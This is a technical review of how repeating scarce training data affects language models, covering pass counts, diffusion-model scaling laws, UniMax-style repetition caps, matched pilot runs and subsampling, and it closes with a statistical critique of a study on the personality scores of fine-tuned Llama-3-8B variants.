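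Changes to training can also interfere with each other. Replacing 15% of tokens and predicting further ahead each worked well alone, but together they reached only 3.995, probably because distant tokens are too hard to predict from corrupted text. Reducing the replacements to 5% and adding reversed sequences produced the best result in the table.

That combination needs more than four times the computation of ordinary training to reach its best result. Replacing 15% of tokens achieves most of the gain in 28 passes, so it is the better trade-off. All the runs used a weight decay of 0.033, far below the 0.8 that Kim and colleagues found best for a model of the same size. Stronger decay might have achieved some of the same gain without extra computation, and nobody has tested these changes together with it.

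### Waiting until the model forgets

A developer can also control how much other training comes between repeats. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* proposes repeating a text only when the model has begun to forget it. To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model once through 500 billion tokens of web text and compared its loss on text from earlier in the run with its loss on unseen text. The reduction in loss on the earlier text was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model trained on it and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same early and late in the run.

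They then trained models from scratch on 800 million tokens of mathematics, always in the same order, and varied the amount of web text per cycle between models. Accuracy peaked after about 30 passes with 850 million tokens per cycle, 125 with 950 million, and 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the cycle to 3.2 billion made little difference.

Spacing can't explain all of this. A cycle with 6% web text did far better than one with none, even though the interval between repeats was almost the same. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the web text. The share of mathematics also fell as the cycles grew, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the later gain came from waiting. The program that would monitor forgetting and decide what to repeat doesn't exist yet.

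If passes over a 20-million-token corpus were spaced 1 billion tokens apart, the corpus would make up 2% of the training mixture, and ten passes would take 10 billion tokens. Such a low weight could also keep the model from learning rare facts at all, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens, as RoBERTa does, and generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling the positions in over several steps. Each training pass hides a random share of the tokens, from very few to nearly all, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. A 20-token sentence can be masked in about a million ways, so each pass over the same text is a largely new prediction task.

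Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted a law for repeated text to about 23,000 measurements of validation loss in such models, all trained from scratch:

L = 1535/N^0.42 + 54.2/(effective data)^0.13

effective data = U × r^1.49 × e^(−((r − 1)/p)^0.4)

p = 254 × U^0.39/N^0.55

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and r the number of passes. The term r^1.49 represents learning from further passes, and the exponential represents overfitting. As r increases, effective data therefore rises and then falls, peaking later for larger corpora and smaller models.

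With 10 million unique tokens, the law predicts that loss will begin to rise after 42 passes for a model with 1 billion parameters and after 11 for one with 10 billion. For a model with 85 million parameters, it predicts about 160 passes, while Yang and colleagues' next-token model of that size did best with 14 on an equally small corpus. Ni and colleagues note that their law tends to predict too many passes, so the real difference is probably smaller.

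This advantage requires a lot of computation. Diffusion models learn less from each token in a single pass. For a given compute budget, the best diffusion model is smaller than the best next-token model and trains on two to five times as much text. A next-token model therefore needs less compute if new text is available. The diffusion model can do better only when text is scarce and the developer has enough compute for many passes.

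Weight decay may also give next-token models part of the advantage. Ni and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models, each with 1 billion parameters, for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Removing weight decay severely harmed the next-token model but hardly affected the diffusion model.

### What the owner of a 20-million-token corpus could use

Averaging the parameters of several runs looks like the best option for someone adapting an existing open-weight model. It needs no new training code, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Four runs of ten passes each, with an equal amount of general text, would take 1.6 billion training tokens in total, a tenth of what each of Kim and colleagues' mathematics models trained on. Their corpus was 200 times larger, so anyone using this method should check that the merged model does better on held-out documents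 than the best single run.

EntroDrop scored highest among the methods that Wang and colleagues tested on finished models with a corpus of this size. It requires changing the training program and gained about a point in mathematics, so hiding random tokens is reasonable to try first. Replacing tokens with random ones is just as easy to add, but its effect on a finished model is unknown. Smaller batches helped Llama on 4 billion tokens, but on 20 million the extra updates in each pass may also cause overfitting sooner, so the owner would have to find the best number of passes again.

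Weight decay can stay at its usual value. Switching to a diffusion model is possible in principle, since the diffusion model Dream was started from an ordinary pretrained model, but the law of Ni and colleagues doesn't cover such conversions. If the corpus is private, the owner needs to repeat the extraction tests after any of these changes, because 50 passes give the model 50 chances to memorize each document. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report whether their models could reproduce training passages.

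## What do repetition caps and subsampling do when domains differ in size?

Most of the experiments so far involve one scarce corpus, but a developer often has several, which can differ greatly in size. A hospital might have a few hundred treatment guidelines, a larger set of discharge letters and a huge archive of journal articles. The rule for dividing training tokens among these corpora also determines how many times the model trains on each one.

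### Four sampling rules

Proportional sampling gives each domain a weight equal to its share of the available text, so every domain gets the same number of passes. Equal sampling gives every domain the same weight, whatever its size. Temperature-based sampling is a compromise between the two. If p is a domain's share of the available text, its weight is

h = p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all domains)

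The constant τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1 the rule is proportional sampling, and as τ grows the weights approach equality. Well-known multilingual models have used values between 1.43 and 3.33.

The fourth rule, equal sampling with a repetition cap, gives domains equal weights unless that would mean too many passes over a small one. In that case, the rest of the small domain's share of training tokens goes to the larger domains. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) proposed this rule for training on many languages at once.

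Suppose a developer has domains of 5 million, 20 million and 500 million tokens and can afford a run of 150 million. The rules divide the run as follows, with the number of passes in brackets:

| Rule | 5M domain | 20M domain | 500M domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 1.4M (0.3) | 5.7M (0.3) | 142.9M (0.3) |
| Temperature of 3.33 | 23.1M (4.6) | 35.0M (1.7) | 91.9M (0.2) |
| Equal | 50M (10) | 50M (2.5) | 50M (0.1) |
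| Equal with a cap of 4 | 20M (4) | 65M (3.3) | 65M (0.1) |

Proportional sampling leaves the smallest domain badly underlearned because the model never reads 71% of it, although reading all of it would take only 3% of the run. Equal sampling gives the smallest domain 10 passes, which may be too many, and leaves 90% of the largest unread. The cap shifts 30 million tokens of training from the smallest domain to the other two. The largest domain still gets far less than one pass, so the model will miss most of what is specific to individual documents there.

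### How UniMax divides the tokens

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the length of the run and the cap, and sort the domains from smallest to largest.
2. Divide the remaining tokens by the number of domains still waiting.
3. If that share would mean more passes over the current domain than the cap allows, give the domain exactly the capped number of passes. Otherwise give it the equal share.
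4. Subtract those tokens from the remainder and go to the next domain.
5. At the end, turn the token counts into sampling weights.

In the example, the equal share starts at 50 million tokens. The smallest domain can supply only 4 × 5 = 20 million, which leaves 130 million for the other two domains, or 65 million each. The 20-million-token domain can supply up to 80 million in four passes, so its 65 million share is within the cap.

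The last step, turning these amounts into weights, can break the cap. If the developer had only the two small domains, four passes over both would come to 100 million tokens. Training for 150 million tokens with the resulting weights would mean six passes over each. To stay within the cap, the developer would have to shorten the run or add a domain large enough to supply the other 50 million tokens, such as general text.

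The advantage of a cap becomes clearer in longer runs. Under the other rules, the number of passes grows in proportion to the length of the run. For the 5-million-token domain:

| Length of the run | Proportional | Temperature of 3.33 | Equal | Cap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.3 passes | 4.6 | 10 | 4 |
| 600 million | 1.1 passes | 18 | 40 | 4 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.9 passes | 46 | 100 | 4 |

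But when the number of passes is fixed, a domain's share of the training data shrinks as the run gets longer. Under the cap, the smallest domain falls from 13% of the shortest run to 1.3% of the longest, which may be too little for the model to learn the domain's rarer facts.

### Little of UniMax's advantage came from repetition

Chung and colleagues worked with mC4, a collection of web pages in more than 100 languages. Its English portion is over 92,000 times larger than its Yoruba portion. Training on a trillion tokens with a sampling temperature of 3.33 would repeat the data for the smallest languages more than 100 times.

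The UniMax paper compared UniMax with temperature sampling, at temperatures of 1 and 3.33, for three model sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At a temperature of 3.33, the largest model clearly overfitted the Yoruba data, the middle one overfitted slightly, and the smallest did not overfit. The smallest did overfit in a run four times as long. None of the UniMax models showed signs of overfitting.

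UniMax also had the best average score at every size on TyDi QA, a test of answering questions in nine languages. English made up only 1% of its training, compared with 47.7% at a temperature of 1, yet the English score was only about 1% lower. UniMax also did better on Swahili than a temperature of 3.33, although that temperature gave the model more Swahili text.

These results are little help in choosing how many repeats to allow, because the main UniMax runs used a cap of 1 and so repeated nothing. Chung and colleagues tested other caps only on the smallest of the three models. The average score was 82.2 with a cap of 1, 81.5 with a cap of 5 and 81.8 with a cap of 10. These differences are small and don't follow a steady trend, so they could be due to chance. TyDi QA also doesn't include Yoruba, so it can't show how the cap affected the language with the least text. Chung and colleagues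 expect the best cap to depend on the length of the run, because in a long enough run a cap of 1 makes the smallest languages a tiny share of the training text.

UniMax's advantage over a temperature of 3.33 could also come from how it treats larger languages. It both repeats small languages less and weights large ones more equally, and the experiments don't separate these two changes. The models were also an older type, trained to fill in missing stretches of text.

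Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) applied UniMax to code in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*. They trained models with 1 billion, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on 14 programming languages, either in natural proportions or with UniMax caps of 1 to 4 epochs. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs works. Balancing the languages raised pass@k by 12% on average. It rose by 66% for the seven languages with the least code, such as Rust, Julia and Haskell, and fell by 13% for the seven with the most.

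The paper's introduction gives the gain for scarce languages as 39.70% instead. It gives the same figure for the smallest model's loss on common languages, so one of the two may be an error. That loss shrank to 2.47% for the largest model, a change Orlanski and colleagues attribute to model size. But the largest model also trained on five times as many tokens as the smallest, which may have helped just as much.

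UniMax does not use any measure of how useful a domain is. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares it with a method that estimates each source's usefulness from small training runs. At the largest compute budget, UniMax had lower loss on translation (2.07 against 2.17) and science questions (1.37 against 1.39), but higher loss on mathematics (1.01 against 0.99) and code (0.95 against 0.93). A rule based only on domain sizes is therefore a reasonable starting point when a developer has not measured how useful the domains are.

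### The limits that open models use

Developers of recent open models mostly stop at four to seven passes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its model family, gives a limit of about 4 to 7 repeats for any domain in pretraining. The developers also repeat better web pages more often. They divide each topic into bands by quality score and allow at most seven copies of the best text. In their example, they discard the worst 40% of pages and use the best 5% seven times.

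The published token counts show how often the model read each source on average:

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the training mixture | Average passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |
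| Other web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 0.6 |

The smallest source, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, got less than one pass, so the limit was only a maximum. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, comes closer to treating the limit as a target. Its plan allowed at most six repeats in a run of a trillion tokens, and the smaller sources, which were assumed to be of high quality, were repeated six times.

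In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) also used a cap of six passes for continued pretraining, based on the 2023 work by Muennighoff and colleagues. They adapted small English models to 12 languages with a modified version of UniMax. Swedish got one pass over 64 billion tokens, and Northern Sámi got six over 75 million. Even after six passes, Northern Sámi made up only about 0.1% of the text in the 12 languages. Yet it benefited more consistently than any other target language from joint training, compared with models adapted to a single language, apparently because related and unrelated languages supplied something that the Sámi text lacked.

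*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses temperature-based sampling instead of repetition caps. Its exponent of 0.3 is equivalent to the temperature of 3.33 that Chung and colleagues argued against.

### How a cap changes the rest of the mixture

The Olmo developers set their weights with a method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe in detail. They first train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula that predicts test performance from the weights. Then they choose the mixture with the best predicted performance, subject to

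weight of a domain ≤ cap × unique tokens in the domain / total training tokens

This rearranges the formula for the number of passes. A cap of 7 limits the weight of the mathematical web pages in the table to 4.0%, and the final mixture gave them 2.6%.

Chen, Murray and colleagues tested where the cap should apply by dividing web text into 24 topics and training models with 1 billion parameters on mixtures of them. Applying a cap of 4 only when choosing the final mixture gave an average error of 0.765 bits per byte. Applying it only to the small training runs gave 0.775, and one topic still ended up with five passes. Applying it in both places gave 0.786, probably because the small runs then covered too narrow a range of mixtures. All three versions used a cap, so the comparison doesn't show that a cap is better than none.

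They also recalculated the best mixture for caps of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and for no cap. As the cap loosened, the weight of useful topics such as software development rose steadily, while that of literature fell. Literature had a larger weight under tighter caps mainly because those caps limited the weight of more useful topics. A cap on one domain can thus change what the model learns from the others. For example, tightening a cap on code can make the model more literary.

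The repetition cap has to be set separately from this method. The small models train on 3 billion tokens, and the larger ones train on 100 billion. At the same weight, a domain that gets five passes in a 100-billion-token run gets only 0.15 passes in a 3-billion-token run, so the small-model runs can't show any harm from repetition.

Limits of four to seven passes are well below the 15 to 20 useful passes in the mixture experiments, but the aims are different. The Olmo developers wanted good average results on dozens of tasks, and another pass over mathematics displaces text that helps with other tasks. For a developer who cares mainly about one scarce domain, these limits are a cautious default, and the best number of passes may be considerably higher.

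### Two scarce domains need different numbers of passes

Sedova and colleagues tested sampling rules on two scarce domains, Wikipedia and scientific papers, mixed with general web text. Their middle setting had 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and 500 million tokens of papers. Other settings had a fifth as much of both or five times as much. The corpus of papers was five times the size of the Wikipedia corpus in all but one setting. The models had 101 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens.

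They compared equal and proportional weights for the two domains, trying many values for the domains' combined share of the run. Proportional weights give both corpora the same number of passes, while equal weights give Wikipedia five times as many as the papers. Average loss was lower with proportional weights when data was scarce and with equal weights when it was plentiful, with the switch near the middle data setting. Perhaps equal weights make the model overfit a very small Wikipedia corpus, while a larger one can still benefit from the extra passes.

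The results for the separate domains don't fully agree with this. With the largest corpora, proportional weights lowered the loss on papers by 0.12, while equal weights lowered the loss on Wikipedia by only 0.03. By these numbers, proportional weights would be better on average even where data was plentiful. It is clearer which domain each weighting favours than when the better choice switches. Equal weights favour the smaller domain and proportional weights favour the larger one, which was Wikipedia when Sedova and colleagues reversed the sizes.

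Choosing the number of passes separately for each domain gave a lower average loss than the best proportional mixture. Sedova and colleagues predicted the best count for each corpus using their mixture law, which they had fitted to runs with a single scarce domain. The predicted counts were 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. A single model trained with these counts still did worse than separate models for each domain.

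The corpus of papers was five times larger than the Wikipedia corpus, so 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over the papers give Wikipedia about 0.4 times the weight of the papers. This ratio would be 0.2 with proportional weights and 1 with equal weights. A temperature of about 1.8 would give the same ratio, but a developer could not know that in advance.

The counts of 35 and 17 come from small models with a constant learning rate, so they aren't a recommendation for larger ones. They suggest that a single cap for all domains is too crude. UniMax works as well with a different cap for each domain, and the caps needn't be precise. Sedova and colleagues found a wide range of pass counts that did at least as well as the best count would with 10% less computation, and the range was especially wide for small corpora.

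### Shrinking the corpus for a pilot run

Finding the best repetition counts takes experiments, and developers usually run short pilots first to save computation. A shorter run on the same corpus repeats it less often, so its results can be very misleading. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested shrinking every source by the same factor as the run, a remedy that first appeared in the 2025 report on the model MiniMax-01.

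Let T be the length of the full run, U the number of unique tokens in the scarce corpus and h its weight. The full run makes h × T/U passes. If the developer divides both the run and the corpus by S, the number of passes is

h × (T/S) / (U/S) = h × T/U

so it doesn't change. Subsampling here serves only to make the pilot realistic, and the full run still uses the whole corpus.

Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, into general web text for a full run of 3.74 billion tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best weight for WikiText was 15%, or 4.8 passes. An ordinary pilot one sixteenth as long has 234 million tokens, so even a weight of 100% means only two passes. The pilot showed no harm from repetition and did best when trained on WikiText alone. In the full run, that mixture would mean 32 passes over WikiText and no general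 text.

The matched pilot was also one sixteenth as long, but it used only 7.3 million tokens of WikiText, so each weight gave the same number of passes as in the full run. It did best with a WikiText weight of 5%. This is 0.10 from the true optimum, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary pilot. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern at most model sizes:

| Parameters | Best WikiText weight in the full run | Ordinary pilot | Matched pilot |
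| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| 124 million | 35% | 100% | 15% |
| 345 million | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 757 million | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 1.17 billion | 15% | 100% | 5% |

The matched pilot gave too low a weight every time, and did so again at all five sizes when biomedical abstracts replaced WikiText. A likely reason is that shrinking the corpus preserves the number of passes but leaves the model with a sixteenth as many unique tokens for each parameter. Each repeat then does more damage than in the full run, according to the penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues. A developer can therefore treat the matched pilot's weight as a lower bound.

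The error was largest for the smallest model, which needed about 24 passes in the full run and had too little text to learn from in the pilot. The same problem could affect small specialist corpora. A sixteenth of a 20-million-token corpus is 1.25 million tokens, far less than anything Zhou and colleagues tested, so a pilot that keeps a quarter or half of the corpus would be safer.

Ordinary pilots can also work if the developer runs several of different lengths and extends the trend. For the largest model, two ordinary pilots predicted the best WikiText weight to within 0.09, about as well as one matched pilot, but they used 19% as many tokens as the full run, while the matched pilot used 6%. Four ordinary pilots came within 0.014 but used 94% as many tokens as the full run. These percentages count one run at each length, and a real search repeats each length with many weights. The matched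 pilot therefore avoids a large error with little compute, but a developer with more compute can get a more accurate estimate from several ordinary pilots.

Zhou and colleagues also mixed both scarce corpora with web text. They now needed two matched pilots instead of one to find the best tested mixture for the 757-million-parameter model, which gave each scarce corpus a weight of 17.5%. Reusing the weights that had been best for each corpus alone, 15% and 20%, raised the loss by only 0.005, which is within the variation between random seeds. This supports Sedova and colleagues' approach of choosing the number of passes for each domain separately. Reusing the separate weights worked less well for the 124-million-parameter model, where weights of 35% each left only 30% for general text and raised the loss by 0.025.

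### Cutting every domain to the size of the smallest

A researcher who wants to compare domains may instead subsample them all to the size of the smallest, as Wang and colleagues did in their personality study. In the three-domain example, each domain would keep 5 million tokens. A run of 150 million tokens would then include 50 million from each domain, or 10 passes over each.

Equal sampling also gives every domain 50 million training tokens, but the number of passes ranges from 0.1 to 10. If a model trained mostly on the smallest domain behaved differently from one trained mostly on the largest, the cause could be the content or the repetition. After equal-size subsampling, the domains have the same weight and the same number of unique tokens and passes, so it is much easier to attribute a difference to the text itself.

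The cost is the loss of 75% of the middle domain and 99% of the largest. Suppose that 100 different documents in the largest domain mention a certain drug interaction. The two methods give the model about the same number of exposures to it, but in very different forms:

| | Equal sampling | Cut to 5 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens read from the largest domain | 50 million | 50 million |
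| Different tokens among them | 50 million | 5 million |
| Expected number of documents mentioning the interaction | 10 | 1 |
| Expected exposures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no document mentions it | under 0.01% | 37% |

With equal sampling, the model will probably read about ten different descriptions of the interaction, whereas with the cut corpus it will more likely read one or two descriptions ten times each, or none. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments suggest that varied descriptions prepare a model to answer questions much better than repeated ones. Cutting the large domain is therefore usually a mistake when the aim is to learn as much as possible from it, unless it contains so many rare facts that the model would otherwise learn none of them.

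Equal token counts also don't make the samples equally varied. Five million tokens could be 40 or 50 novels, or 25,000 forum posts of 200 tokens each. The novels might come from only a few dozen authors, so replacing several authors could change the sample's average style. Laboratory reports that follow one template vary even less, so ten passes over them may be closer to hundreds of passes over the same few sentences. Reporting the number of authors, the typical document length and the amount of near-duplicate text would help readers judge how comparable the samples are.

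Subsampling also exposes the domains to chance unequally, because training uses all of the smallest domain but only one random sample of each larger one. A researcher can check how much the choice of sample matters by drawing several from a larger domain and training a model on each. If those models differ from one another as much as they differ from the model trained on the smallest domain, the comparison hasn't shown a difference between the domains.

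Comparing equal-size samples can also lead a developer to choose data that trains a worse model. In the quality comparison by Sedova and colleagues, the top 1% of web text did best when all samples were the same size, but broader bands did better when each band was used at its natural size.

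## What does one equal-sized pass over different corpora do to personality scores?

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang and colleagues trained copies of one model on equal amounts of different kinds of text and gave each copy a personality questionnaire. Their published results give little support to their conclusions that the text gives a model a stable personality and that this personality affects how well the model reasons. Most of the scores are close to those of a model that answers at random, and the links to reasoning and to features of the text are weak or the opposite of what they proposed.

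### Eleven models with invented roles

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, a base model with no instruction training. They used 12 corpora from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and asked GPT-5 to suggest combinations that would each suit a role. They then trained 11 variants of the model. For example, they trained the Legal Analyst on court opinions, the Health Advisor on biomedical papers and Wikipedia, and the Technical Communicator on Stack Exchange discussions and GitHub code.

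The names can mislead. The Patent Strategist trained on philosophy papers and court opinions, although the Pile has a separate collection of patent texts.

Each variant trained for one pass over 68,551,839 tokens from its corpus, in sequences of 512, with a peak learning rate of 10^-5. Wang and colleagues mention no replay and no repeated runs with different random seeds. A difference between two variants could therefore come from the kind of text, the particular sample of it, or chance in training.

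### How the personality test works

The Big Five personality dimensions are openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organized, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, forgiving) and neuroticism (anxious, tense). In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) turned Big Five questionnaires for people into a multiple-choice test for language models called the Machine Personality Inventory.

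Each item is a short statement such as "You love to help others". The model chooses one of five options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". If agreement indicates more of the trait, "Very Accurate" scores 5 and "Very Inaccurate" scores 1. For a statement such as "You often make last-minute plans", which indicates low conscientiousness, the scoring runs the other way. A trait's score is the average over its statements:

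score = (sum of item scores for the trait) / (number of items for the trait)

The standard deviation of the item scores, σ, measures how much the answers vary. A person with a settled trait should answer statements about it consistently, so Jiang and colleagues consider a model's personality evident only if its score is far from 3 and its σ is low. They calculated that people have a σ of about 1.

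### Most scores are close to chance

A model that picked one of the five options at random would have an expected score of 3 on every trait and a σ of √2, or about 1.41. The table compares this with some of the scores that Wang and colleagues report from the 1,000-item version of the test. The human averages come from a 120-item version.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average σ |
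| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Patent Strategist | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 | 1.41 |
| Health Advisor | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 1.42 |
| Biomedical Expert | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 1.50 |
| Technical Communicator | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 | 1.18 |
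| Legal Analyst | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 1.10 |
| Average of all 11 variants | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 2.92 | 1.30 |
| People | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 | 1.03 |

The Health Advisor's conscientiousness score of 3.46 is further from 3 than any other score in the study. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, had scores between 2.98 and 3.05 when Jiang and colleagues gave it the same test.

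To tell whether a difference is larger than chance, one needs the number of items for each trait. Neither paper states it, but 1,000 items divided among five traits would be about 200 each. The standard error of a score is then 1.4/√200, or about 0.10. For the difference between two models it is about 0.14, so a difference smaller than about 0.28 could easily be chance. (The margin would be narrower if the models tended to give similar answers to the same statements.)

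The 11 variants and five traits allow 55 comparisons with the original model. The difference exceeds 0.28 in 14 of them, while chance would produce about 3 if the comparisons were independent. All 14 are decreases, and 11 are in extraversion or neuroticism. But the comparisons aren't independent, because every variant is compared with the same original score for each trait. If the original model's 3.33 for extraversion is somewhat high by chance, every variant will seem to have become less extraverted.

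Comparing the variants with each other avoids this problem. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 for extraversion and 0.09 for agreeableness, and chance alone would produce about 0.09, so there is no sign that the choice of corpus affected these two traits. The standard deviation is higher for openness and conscientiousness, at 0.15 each, and for neuroticism, at 0.13. These larger differences probably don't come from random variation in the answers, but without repeated runs, they could still come from random variation in training.

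### The corpora may have changed how the models use the scale

The variants differ more clearly in σ than in their scores. On all five traits, σ is between 1.07 and 1.13 for the Legal Analyst and between 1.46 and 1.58 for the Biomedical Expert. With about 1,000 answers per model, this gap is far too large to come from chance variation in the answers. This means the Biomedical Expert chose the two "Very" options more often, while the Legal Analyst stayed closer to the middle of the scale.

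Other kinds of further training can also change how often a model chooses the ends of a rating scale. In an experiment from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rated itself from 1 to 5 while playing assigned characters. It chose 1 or 5 in 29.8% of its answers before fine-tuning, 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code and 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

A low σ can suggest a consistent personality even when a model's answers don't depend on the statements. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested five base models on the same 1,000 items, and OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93% of them. Because this answer scores 2 on some items and 4 on others, the model's σ was close to the human level and its trait scores were near 3.

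A preference for one option can also shift the scores. A model that always chooses "Very Accurate" scores 3.62 for neuroticism and 3.38 for openness, because agreeing with most of those statements raises the score. If further training made a model switch from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate" on a random quarter of the neuroticism items, its neuroticism score would rise by about 0.31 without the model becoming more anxious. That increase is as large as most of the differences above.

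### Do base models take the statement into account?

Song and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the options. GPT-NeoX-20B had chosen "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of the statements. With the order reversed, its neuroticism score fell from 3.60 to 2.38, because it kept choosing the option labelled A. When they removed the letters, four of the five models chose "Very Accurate" for every statement in either order. These models also gave the same answer when the statement was blank.

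Llama-3-8B is newer and more capable, so its answers may depend more on what the statements say. Its extraversion score of 3.33 is about 3.5 standard errors above 3, which suggests that it doesn't answer entirely at random. However, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports a similar problem in a study that included base Llama 3 models. The study gave 43 models multiple-choice questions from the US census survey, and all of them favoured the option labelled A. Averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' probabilities were nearly equal for every answer. Census questions don't measure personality, but these had the same multiple-choice format as the personality items.

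Wang and colleagues report no results with the answer options in reversed order or with the statement left blank. Either check would have taken little work and could have helped distinguish a change in the trait from a change in the model's preference for particular answer options.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested the base Llama-3-8B, five other base models and the instruction-trained version of each. They repeated a Big Five questionnaire with three prompts and three temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), running each combination three times. The base models' scores varied significantly more than the instruction-trained models' scores on every trait except agreeableness. They were also less strongly and less consistently related to scores on a separate self-control questionnaire. For example, neuroticism was unrelated to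 self-control in the base models, whereas in people it goes with lower self-control.

Instruction training made the answers more stable, but they were still poor predictors of behaviour. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the relationships between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but did not make it give in to users more often.

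*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also reports that when models played assigned characters, their Big Five answers were about as internally consistent as people's, but the correlation between those answers and behaviour was only 0.06 to 0.07.

However, the test can register a large, deliberate change in an instruction-trained model. Jiang and colleagues used detailed prompts to give GPT-3.5 a strong trait, and its questionnaire scores moved in the expected direction. They then asked it to write about everyday situations. Around 90% of human judges recognized the change when the prompt made the model more or less extraverted, but only 45% recognized lower conscientiousness. These results don't show that the test can detect differences of 0.2 or 0.3 between base models.

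Wording is a further source of error. According to Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, small changes in phrasing can shift a model's score considerably. They propose a measure based on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They record the average activations under a prompt that encourages a trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. The position of the neutral average between the other two gives a fraction c, and the score is

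score = low score + c × (high score − low score)

where an automatic judge supplies the low and high scores from the model's answers to the first two prompts. Ma and colleagues report that this measure is much more stable when the prompts change. Stability alone doesn't establish that it measures personality, but a measure less dependent on option letters would be useful for comparing base models.

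### The claimed advantage of a suppressed personality

Wang and colleagues also tested the variants on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. They grouped the questions into seven fields. The table shows accuracy in some of them:

| Model | Law, MMLU | Law, MMLU-Pro | Science and engineering, MMLU-Pro | Social science, MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
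| Llama-3-8B | 73.9% | 21.9% | 30.4% | 39.5% |
| Technical Communicator | 74.0% | 21.3% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| Literary Classicist | 71.7% | 24.4% | 27.2% | 38.3% |
| Patent Strategist | 72.7% | 18.9% | 26.6% | 34.3% |
| Legal Analyst | 70.2% | 20.4% | 24.7% | 34.3% |
| Health Advisor | 68.4% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 30.4% |

Further training mostly lowered scores. Across both tests, the variants did better than the original model in only 5 of 154 comparisons. Wang and colleagues write that the Patent Strategist improved in legal reasoning, but it scored below the original model on both law measures, as did the Legal Analyst. The model trained on old books had the best law score on MMLU-Pro.

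The paper's central claim about reasoning is that models with weaker social traits do better on complex problems, which it calls a "suppression advantage". Its example is the Technical Communicator, which scores low on extraversion and agreeableness. This model did better than most other variants, but on MMLU-Pro it did worse than the original model in all seven fields. The Inventive Technologist has the same extraversion score and the Legal Analyst has a slightly lower agreeableness score, yet both scored about 3 points lower than the Technical Communicator in science and engineering.

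The claim also conflicts with their finding that more extraverted models do better on MMLU-Pro. They report correlations of 0.43 with science and engineering scores and 0.48 with social science scores. These depend almost entirely on the original model, which has both the highest extraversion score and the highest accuracy in these fields. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published tables are about −0.06 and 0.11, so extraversion had almost no relationship with either score among the models that had further training.

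Even the reported correlations are weak evidence. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five traits, seven fields and two tests give 70 correlations, and if personality and accuracy were unrelated, we would expect about 11 of them to be at least 0.43.

To reconcile the findings, Wang and colleagues argue that models succeed at two extremes, as "expressive generalists" or "suppressed specialists", and that those in between fail. Llama-3-8B is their example of an expressive generalist, but it is the only model that had no further training, so personality isn't needed to explain its high accuracy.

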